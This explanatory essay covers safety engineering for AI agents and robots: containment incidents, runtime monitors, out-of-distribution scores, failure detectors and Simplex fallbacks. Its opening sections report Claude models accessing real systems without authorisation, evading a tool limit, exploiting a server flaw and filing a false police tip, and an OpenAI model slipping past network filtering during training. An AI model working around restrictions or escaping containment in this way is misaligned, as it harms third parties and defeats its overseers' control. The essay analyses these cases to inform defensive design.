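A test copy protects real systems only if it has no connection to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its AI model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Claude had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the test environment's configuration.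 It now asks testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it can't.

### What Claude did on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released by Anthropic on 9 October, describes more cases. In tests and in work by Anthropic's staff, Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, reached data without the required token or fee, evaded a limit in its own tool for fetching web pages, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

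One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody forwarded it to the police.

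Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The model was allowed to do anything the list didn't prohibit, and the company acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Even a more careful list would have depended on the model to obey it. A browser tool that could open pages but not submit forms would have stopped the tip, even if nobody had thought of police websites. But it would also have been much less useful, because much of what people want from a web agent, such as booking a table, involves submitting a form.

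Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A delay that long also weakens any daily limit. If the refund agent's daily cap of $1,000 were its only protection, an error that went unnoticed for 72 days could cost $72,000.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a design measure, since a model with no connection can't submit online forms. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the described cases in the company's tests. That result gives less assurance of safety than the suspension does, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the tools.

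The company attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip seems to be an exception, because nothing was blocking the model and it was apparently just producing example content. A limit on forms would have worked in both cases, but training a model to give up sooner would probably not have prevented the tip.

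### Containment and a 35-second halt at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar failure on 20 September 2026. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was acceptably safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A permission list sets an exact boundary only if every request passes through the program that checks it.

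TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company had decided to end all internet access during such training.

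In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new safety measures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three nested barriers around models in training. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

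OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, similar to a robot's safety controller, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a working stop command. It also halts the output if Control Room itself goes down. The brakes on many industrial robots work on the same principle, with springs that hold them closed unless electric power keeps them open.

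A fast halt shortens the time in which a model can do harm, but it doesn't limit how much the model can do in that time. An agent that takes one action per second takes 35 actions before a 35-second halt, compared with 9,000 in two and a half hours. But 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. At the same pace, they would take 350,000 actions in 35 seconds, on top of whatever they did before anyone raised the alarm. The barriers therefore matter more than the halt. For a vehicle, 35 seconds would be far too slow, because a car at 50 km/h travels almost 500 metres in that time.

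The barriers apply only to models in training. OpenAI has strong reasons for caution, but it gives up most of the containment once it wants useful work from a model. When its employees begin to use a model for their own work, before public release, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. The company then relies more on the model's training, on monitoring, and on an automatic review that sends risky actions back to the employee.

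### The cost to a general-purpose system

That choice supports a serious objection to tight limits. People buy a general-purpose robot or agent because they can't list its tasks in advance. If every new kind of step needs a new permission, they might as well use an ordinary program that performs only the listed steps.

The objection is strong against limits on tasks but weaker against limits on harm, which can be set without predicting the task. A robot that obeys the force limits and moves at half a metre per second can still fold laundry and load a dishwasher in a house it has never seen, though slowly. A refund agent with a $50 cap can still handle any kind of complaint in any language, and if 97% of refunds are $50 or less, it needs a person for only 3%.

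Limits that are too tight can also be dangerous. Anthropic warns that when a task is impossible as set, agents often look for other ways to complete it, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area. It therefore asks testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable. People similarly share passwords to avoid a slow approval process. An operator who tightens a limit should check that the agent can still do its job or easily hand it to a person.

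The operator can also sensibly start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates, but a good record under a low limit is weaker evidence about a higher one than it appears to be. A shop that raises its cap from $50 to $500 may attract fraudsters who had no interest in $50. A robot that has carried cups for a year without hurting anyone hasn't shown that it can safely carry a pan of hot oil. The same operator may soon have to set both financial and physical limits, since Anthropic is previewing a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, initially with research laboratories and manufacturers.

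The objection is correct for some tasks, because the hazard is part of what makes the system useful. A taxi that never exceeds walking pace isn't worth taking, and a robot that can't handle anything hot can't cook dinner. Driving more slowly still makes a crash less severe, but a car at ordinary road speed can kill, so the safety of its passengers and the people around it also depends on the car detecting when conditions have become unfamiliar.

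## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

Engineers detect unfamiliar conditions with a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system during operation and signals when an assumption behind its safety no longer holds. A monitor can check whether the system is outside its stated operational design domain (ODD), whether the current input is unlike the model's training data, or whether the model's output is likely to be wrong.

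Checks on the operating domain, the input and the output often give different results. The rare European traffic sign in the example from Hodge and colleagues is inside the stated domain but unlike the training data. If a sign was in the training data but the model never learned to recognize it, only a check on the output can reveal the problem. An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause an error, because a model may still read a faded or unusual sign correctly. None of these checks helps when a car detects a hazard correctly but still drives into it.

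### Three monitors on the same runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in images from an aircraft's landing approach. The researchers trained a small object-detection model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The model made an error on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that matched the true one too loosely.

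The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and tilt were within stated ranges, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. During development, the researchers had used the same check to remove training images outside the stated domain, leaving 64% of the original set. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and variety of pixel values, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The output monitor recorded the model's internal values during correct detections in training, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside the recorded ranges.

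The table gives the results as percentages of all test images. The last column shows how many errors a monitor would remove by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors removed | Errors remaining | Correct outputs rejected | Errors removed by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
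| Output | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors removed about half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of the images. Among the images they accepted, the share with errors fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The input monitor did hardly better than chance, while the output monitor removed almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions for which its makers have evidence, whether or not the model would fail outside them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

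A second experiment used the same images, damaged with glare, fog, noise and two kinds of blur. The ODD monitor couldn't detect the damage because the aircraft's position and tilt stayed the same. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images and the input monitor rejected every one, while the output monitor removed only 5 percentage points of the errors. In the heaviest fog, the input monitor rejected about 95% of images, although the model was still right on 71% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, the input monitor removed fewer errors than random rejection would have, so its four measurements apparently don't capture that kind of damage.

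### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

Brightness and edges are crude summaries of an image, so most out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods use numbers from inside the model instead. An image classifier first turns an image into a list of features, h, which summarise its content. It then produces one raw output, z, for each class, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A baseline for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution examples in neural networks*, used the highest softmax probability. The softmax function converts the raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and a low highest probability suggests an unfamiliar input:

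p = max over i of e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … ).

This score depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, so it discards their overall level. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based out-of-distribution detection*, kept that information in a score called energy, which is higher for unfamiliar inputs. In its simplest form it is

E = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … ).

Other scores measure how far the features are from those of the training data. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A simple unified framework for detecting out-of-distribution samples and adversarial attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average training features, μ, and gives more weight to directions in which the training data varies little:

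d² = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ),

where S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution detection with deep nearest neighbors*, measured the distance from h to the kth-closest training example, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data.

In a made-up example, a classifier has three classes and two features. In the training data, the features are uncorrelated and both average zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

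| | Ordinary frame | Unfamiliar frame |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 8, 2, 1 | 3, −3, −4 |
| Highest softmax probability | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Energy | −8.0 | −3.0 |
| Features | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Closest training example | (2, 0.1) | (2, 1.2) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The softmax probability is the same for both frames because the gaps between the raw outputs are the same in each. The other scores distinguish the frames. However, an unfamiliar object can also produce large raw outputs, and then the energy score would fail to flag it too.

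The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. As Hyndman and Frazier (2026) explain in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, low probability and large distance from the centre are equivalent only if the data forms a single symmetrical cluster. Suppose half of a car's training images were taken at night, with brightness around 20, and half during the day, with brightness around 80, and each half has a standard deviation of 5. The average brightness is 50. An image with a brightness of 50, perhaps from thick smoke at noon, is unlike any training image, yet its Mahalanobis distance is zero, while its nearest neighbour in the training data would be about 15 units away.

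Hyndman and Frazier instead score an observation by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability density. In this example, the smoky image has a surprisal of about 20.5, compared with 3.2 for a typical daytime image. However, the developer has to know that the data has two clusters, and a wrong model can assign low probability to the wrong regions. Lee and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest class average, but one class, such as cars, may contain separate clusters for day and night.

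All four scores use the model's own features or outputs, so Dario and colleagues would classify them as checks on the model rather than on the input. When a high score raises an alarm, the scene may be unfamiliar, or the model may have misread a familiar one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the detector correctly flags 3.4 frames an hour on average and raises about 1,800 false alarms.

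Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of frames that are unfamiliar, T is the share of unfamiliar frames the detector flags, and F is the share of ordinary frames it wrongly flags. Here the result is about 0.2%. Raising T from 95% to 100% would hardly change it. For half of the alarms to be right, F would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 10,500.

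Setting a threshold that strict takes a lot of data. Hyndman and Frazier suggest that at least ten ordinary observations should lie beyond the threshold, which here requires about 105,000 ordinary frames. A car records that many in three hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If only one frame every ten seconds counts as a separate observation, the car needs about 290 hours. When there is less data, Hyndman and Frazier fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate from it.

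Engineers can also combine frames over time. Suppose the car divides its driving into half-seconds and raises an alarm only if at least four of the five frames in one look unfamiliar. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary half-second is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003.

The chance of detecting an unfamiliar condition that lasts the whole half-second rises from 95% to about 98%. With 7,200 half-seconds in an hour, the car now has one false alarm about every 4.6 hours. If one half-second in 10,000 is unfamiliar, roughly three-quarters of its alarms are correct. The drawback is a delay of up to half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

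But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. A mural, a reflection on a wet road or dirt on the lens that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in each of the next four as well. Suppose such lasting causes account for a fifth of the false alarms, or 1% of ordinary frames, and each affects all five frames of every half-second in which it appears. The four-of-five rule can't remove these errors, so the car has about 72 false alarms an hour and only about 1% of its alarms are right. Counting a ten-second mural as one alarm instead of 20 makes the figures look better, but the car still spends 36 seconds of every hour responding to false alarms.

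Missed detections also persist, since a model that misses an object in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. Averaging over more frames doesn't solve either problem. A second sensor may help if its errors have different causes. For example, a mural that causes errors in a camera system registers as a flat wall on lidar, though thick fog can affect both.

Robot developers often use a running average for the same purpose. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a score for robots, with a weight of 0.9 on the previous average and 0.1 on the newest reading. The researchers found that this score needed strong smoothing to detect failures well. With these weights, the average takes seven readings to register half of a sudden jump.

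The operator of an AI agent has the same problem with rare events but more time to deal with it. Suppose a shop's refund agent receives 5,000 requests a day, five of which it can't handle. A monitor that flags 90% of those five and wrongly flags 2% of the rest raises about 104 alarms a day, of which only about 4% are correct. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each alarm can check them all in under an hour while the refunds wait. A car in traffic can't wait for a review, so it needs a much lower false-alarm rate or a response that does little harm when the alarm is false.

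### What familiar data cannot teach

Any detector that learns only from familiar data also has a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, no learning method can be guaranteed to approach the lowest error possible for detectors of its type for every kind of unfamiliar input, even as the amount of familiar data grows. This is the case, for example, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap.

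For example, suppose familiar inputs give sensor readings spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all inputs during operation are unfamiliar. In one town, unfamiliar inputs give readings between 8 and 10. The best detector there flags everything above 8. It wrongly flags a fifth of familiar inputs, for an overall error rate of 10%. In another town, unfamiliar inputs give readings between 20 and 30. The best detector there flags everything above 10 and makes no errors.

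The familiar training data is identical in both towns, so a method that learns only from that data will produce the same detector for both. If the detector flags readings above 8, it has an avoidable error of 10% in the second town. If it flags only those above 10, it misses every unfamiliar input in the first town, which is an error of 50%. Collecting more familiar readings wouldn't help the developer tell which town the detector is for.

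Useful detectors are still possible under the theorem, which concerns methods that must approach the best possible error against every kind of unfamiliar input. A car maker may be satisfied with a detector that works against fog, sensor damage and unknown road signs, and a detector can prevent accidents even if its error is well short of the best possible. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible under some restrictions, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite but so large that this result gives a developer little idea of how much data to collect.

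The result means that a developer has to make an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will be like. One way to do this is to collect examples, but the detector's performance then depends on how well they match what the system encounters in use. A high score on fog is therefore weak evidence that the detector will flag smoke, and almost no evidence that it will flag an object nobody has photographed.

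### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement

A lorry carrying traffic lights is difficult for all of these scores because no object in the picture is new. The model was trained on thousands of lorries and traffic lights, and may identify both correctly with high probability. The error comes afterwards, if the driving software treats the traffic lights on the lorry as signals that control the road. In a similar case, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an angle, although pickups and tow trucks are both common.

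Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models*, proposed using a language model's general knowledge to find such cases. An object detector first produces a written list of what is in the camera image. The language model then receives this list and a prompt to check whether anything in the scene could cause the vehicle to make a mistake. Their simulated driving tests included a lorry carrying traffic lights and a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Even without training examples of that scene, a language model can recognise that traffic lights on a lorry don't control traffic.

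The description can leave out the detail that matters. If it lists a lorry and traffic lights but doesn't say that the lights are on the lorry, the language model has nothing unusual to find. Models that take images directly don't need a description, but they can still misread how objects relate to one another. Almost every busy street contains something unusual, so a prompt that asks only for unusual objects will produce many false alarms. It is better to ask whether anything should change how the car drives.

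Running a language model also takes longer than calculating a score from a model's features. Seligmann and colleagues consider monitors that use language models unsuited to fast failure detection. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts with a fast check, which converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those of ordinary scenes. A larger language model reasons about the scene only if it looks unusual. This saves time on ordinary scenes, but the larger model never examines an unusual scene that the fast check misses.

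### Failure detectors for robots

Robots that use vision-language-action models to follow plain-language instructions routinely encounter unfamiliar arrangements, because each new instruction may combine familiar objects in a new way. A monitor that raised an alarm for every unfamiliar combination would stop the robot during tasks it can do, so researchers have concentrated on predicting whether the current attempt will fail.

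The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small neural network that computes a failure score from the robot model's internal features in less than a millisecond. It was trained on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested on others. The real-world tests used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a Franka arm, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup.

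The researchers measured the chance that a method scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, which would be 50% for random guessing. On unseen tasks, the better version of the detector averaged 78% in simulation, but no method exceeded 64% on the real arm. The researchers suggest that failures in the more varied real tasks had less in common with one another.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors on successful attempts only, because a developer can't collect examples of every way to fail. They tested the detectors on policies that each perform a single task. Four of the tasks were simulated, and in the other two a pair of Franka arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They averaged the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing again scores 50%. The best scores averaged about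 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are based on the best of several scores for each test, and a developer would have to choose one beforehand.

The alarms often matched visible events, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. The most consistent score took about 0.04 seconds to compute at each step, while a competing method that compared 256 possible actions took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for the real robots.

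Seligmann and colleagues also use no failure data. Their method raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the robot model's features and those in its training data. The second measures how much successive plans disagree. The model plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the unused part of the old plan should roughly match the new one. Persistent disagreement suggests that the model is failing, even if the scene looks ordinary.

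The combination of the Mahalanobis score and the comparison of plans was tested on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each robot model. It was scored on the share of alarms that were right and the share of failures it caught across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result. It scored 1.00 on one model's kitchen task but 0.63 on another model's task with cups. The Mahalanobis score tended to give earlier warnings, while the comparison of plans detected erratic movement more reliably.

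A warning is most useful before the mistake happens. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure became apparent. They reasoned that a detector trained on later images would learn what a failed attempt looks like rather than what leads up to one. A language model labelled the time and type of each failure from video for about one cent per failed attempt. Language models can therefore help developers build a monitor even where they are too slow to serve as the monitor.

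The table gives some of their results. The score combines early detections at all false-alarm rates up to 40%. A perfect score is 100, and flagging attempts at random as they begin would score 20.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, familiar parts in new combinations | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71 | 22 | 16 | 20 |
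| Nearest neighbours | 69 | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| SAFE, the version with memory | 63 | 41 | 30 | 25 |
| VLA-TuG | 68 | 47 | 39 | 26 |

The distance scores were the best on familiar tasks but no better than chance on new combinations and new skills, even though they used both failed and successful attempts. The two trained detectors kept some of their accuracy. On the real robot, a Kinova arm with eight tabletop tasks, even VLA-TuG was only slightly better than chance on a task it hadn't trained on. Its one-point lead over SAFE there disappears if the labelled time of each failure moves one second later.

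The distance scores did better in the earlier tests in *SAFE*, which also included a version of the softmax score. On unseen simulated tasks with two robot models, the softmax score reached 54% and 69%, the Mahalanobis distance 59% and 84%, and a nearest-neighbour score 69% and 85%. SAFE's own simpler network reached 73% and 80%, ahead of both distance scores on the first model but behind both on the second. These tests didn't require the alarm to come before the failure, which probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results. Neither comparison includes energy. Together they suggest that a developer shouldn't choose a detector by its results on familiar tasks, since the ranking can reverse on unfamiliar ones.

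### Setting the alarm threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when someone chooses a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The developer records n successful attempts that played no part in training, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score in position

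k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 successful attempts and a limit of 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the score works or how its values are distributed.

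The guarantee limits false alarms during successful attempts but does not limit missed failures. Random scores would also keep false alarms below 5%, but they would miss about 95% of failures. Small samples also restrict how low the guaranteed false-alarm limit can be. With the 12 successful attempts in some of Podolinsky and colleagues' real-robot tests, the lowest possible limit is 1/13, or about 7.7%.

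The more serious problem is that the guarantee holds only if the new attempt comes from the same conditions as the attempts used to set the threshold. In unfamiliar conditions, scores tend to rise even when the robot succeeds, so more successful attempts cross the threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues set a conformal limit of 30% on false alarms in simulated tasks. The average false-alarm rate was 28.6% on new attempts at the same tasks but 56.9% on unseen tasks, so the guarantee failed in the conditions where someone would want a monitor.

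Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty with real robots. They crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. Some detectors, using thresholds from the familiar scenes, marked most attempts as failures, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

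VLA-TuG uses a stricter procedure that limits both false alarms and missed early warnings, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both limits. When set to allow at most 20% false alarms and require at least 35% early detection, the procedure gave a threshold in 7 of 14 simulated tests. On unseen tasks, those seven averaged 15.5% false alarms and 37% early detection, although the false-alarm limit held in only five of them and the detection limit in four. When the procedure gives no threshold, the developer learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough for the stated limits.

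Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate from the two limits that at least 71% of alarms should be right. That figure depends on how often the robot fails, which was in 58% of attempts in their main simulated data. If a robot in service failed in only 1% of attempts, the same limits would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms were right.

The developer can restore the guarantee by using successful attempts from the new conditions to set a new threshold, as Xu and colleagues did for some of their tests. But the robot must work in those conditions before the new threshold exists, so someone has to supervise it or limit its speed and force while it collects the data.

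## Choosing what the system does in unfamiliar conditions

An alarm only protects people if the system responds to it. Designers usually have to choose the response in advance, because there is little time to work one out while a machine is moving. The system can continue more cautiously, hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, stop, retreat to conditions it can handle, or ask a person. A system's fallback is what it does when it can no longer continue its task safely.

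The right response depends on how much time the system has, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether stopping is safe.

| Response | What favours it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue more cautiously | Many alarms are false, and lower speed reduces the likely harm | The hazard doesn't depend on speed |
| Switch to a simpler controller | There is only a fraction of a second to act, or the machine has to keep moving | Both controllers rely on the same wrong information |
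| Stop | The stopped state is stable, and others can get past | The machine blocks a traffic lane or a fire exit |
| Retreat | The system has just come that way without trouble | Conditions have changed there too |
| Ask a person | Waiting is safe, and the person can see what matters | The answer is late or wrong |

The system can also use these responses in sequence. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects something unfamiliar 60 metres ahead. It will get there in 4.3 seconds, too soon for a remote operator to study the scene and answer. If the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it stops after 48 metres, and the operator can then take a minute to answer. Slowing down first keeps the other responses available, if the traffic behind can slow down as well.

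Since many alarms are false, designers also have to consider the harm of responding unnecessarily. If p is the probability that an alarm is right, H the harm of driving into a real hazard and S the harm of stopping, the car should stop when

pH > S.

Suppose 1% of alarms are right. On a quiet street, driving into the hazard might do 200 times as much harm as stopping, so the car should stop. On a motorway, a stopped car is itself dangerous, so the ratio might be only 20, and the same alarm would justify slowing down but not stopping. This is a rough guide at best, because nobody knows the share of correct alarms or the harm ratio well in unforeseen conditions.

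### Simplex: a simple controller behind a capable one

Switching to a simpler controller is the most thoroughly studied of these responses. The usual arrangement is called Simplex, and its best-known form comes from a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) describes it in a doctoral thesis as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

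Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small example. A motor turns a horizontal arm, a pole swings freely at the end of the arm, and the controller has to keep the pole upright. A neural network normally controls the motor. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Engineers write a simple controller that they can analyse mathematically. They estimate the set of states, meaning angles and speeds, from which it can bring the pole back upright.
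2. The neural network controls the motor while the pole stays inside that set.
3. Every 2 milliseconds, a safety monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx. Here x lists the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix that describes the shape of the set. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the set.
4. If the index reaches 1, or the network's commands arrive late, the monitor disconnects the network and the simple controller takes over.
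5. When the index falls below 0.1, the monitor gives control back to the network.

The gap between 1 and 0.1 prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth. When Nesti and colleagues gave the pole a hard push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. In the original arrangement, the simple controller kept control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Their version can return control to the network and also retrains it.

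The monitor checks only whether the simple controller can still recover, regardless of whether a push, a software fault or an unfamiliar condition caused the trouble. This makes Simplex well suited to conditions nobody has listed, and lets engineers replace the neural network without repeating the safety analysis. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to perform the original task.

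However, the monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible. A single bad command could move the pole out of the recoverable set before the next check, so strictly the monitor should predict the next state and test that. Nesti and colleagues left out this step because their computer had little time for extra calculations. They had also estimated the set cautiously, and the problem never occurred in their experiments, but a car maker would need a stronger reason to leave the step out.

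A cautious estimate of where the fallback could recover the system restricts the learned controller, which can operate only within that region. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) ease this restriction for mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and choosing between them according to the situation. The learned controller can then operate in a larger region than any single fallback would allow.

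Two angle sensors give the pendulum's whole state, but no short equation covers everything a car might meet. For a small rover in a corridor, Nesti and colleagues used zones around the vehicle, based on lidar distances, instead of a calculated set of recoverable states. These zones work for any solid obstacle the lidar detects, but if it misses one, the monitor and both controllers share the error. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to AI agents, cites similar experience in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence there is to build the backup differently from the main system.

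### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Stopping can't be the fallback for every machine. If the monitor cut the power to the pendulum's motor, the pole would fall. A two-legged robot would also fall, with much more energy. If a 60 kg robot collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, almost 50 times the kinetic energy of a 20 kg robot arm moving at 1 metre per second. With limp joints, it can reach the floor in about half a second.

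Machine-safety rules generally treat a machine without power as safe. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 halts the machine and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off. ISO has begun a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that stay upright only through active control.

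A category 0 stop makes a standing robot fall. A category 2 stop keeps it upright only if the balance controller still works, which may be in doubt. Category 1 is the most promising because the robot can kneel or sit before the power goes off, but this takes time. Suppose the robot is 1.7 metres tall, can fall in any direction and needs 2 seconds to kneel. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. To finish kneeling before the person comes within falling distance, the robot has to start when the person is 4.9 metres away, which is longer than many kitchens.

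A robot maker can apply Simplex here by adding a separate, simple controller that only balances and kneels. If that fails too, the robot can still bend its knees to reduce the height of the fall and turn away from anyone nearby. A wheeled or four-legged base that stands without power avoids most of the problem, and a robot that never climbs stairs may not need two legs. Even a stable robot may need to finish something before it stops. For example, a robot carrying a hot pan should put it down first, unless the alarm went off because the robot can no longer tell where the worktop is.

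### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into a nearby waterway, according to the San Antonio Report. Nobody was hurt.

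Detection had worked in this case, but the car responded by continuing more cautiously. Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards, but deep water is dangerous at any speed. A 2,200 kg car with a flat, watertight underside of 9 square metres would float once the water rose about 24 centimetres above that underside, and the tyres would lose much of their grip before then.

The recall report describes the defect as slowing without stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. The form's space for the cause is empty, so the reason for this design isn't public. Stopping in a 40 mph lane risks a collision from behind, and a car that stopped for every puddle would create that risk often. But the car had already slowed, so it could probably have stopped short of the water, switched on its hazard lights and asked for help. It could also have turned back, since the road behind it had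 been passable moments earlier.

Waymo changed its operating restrictions the same day. It used weather-related controls and new maps to exclude more times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and applied the change to all 3,791 vehicles. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The company could act this quickly because it owns every affected car. The change narrowed the conditions in which the cars would operate, but the recall report listed the final remedy as still in development. A car that reached deep water despite the restrictions might still slow down and drive into it.

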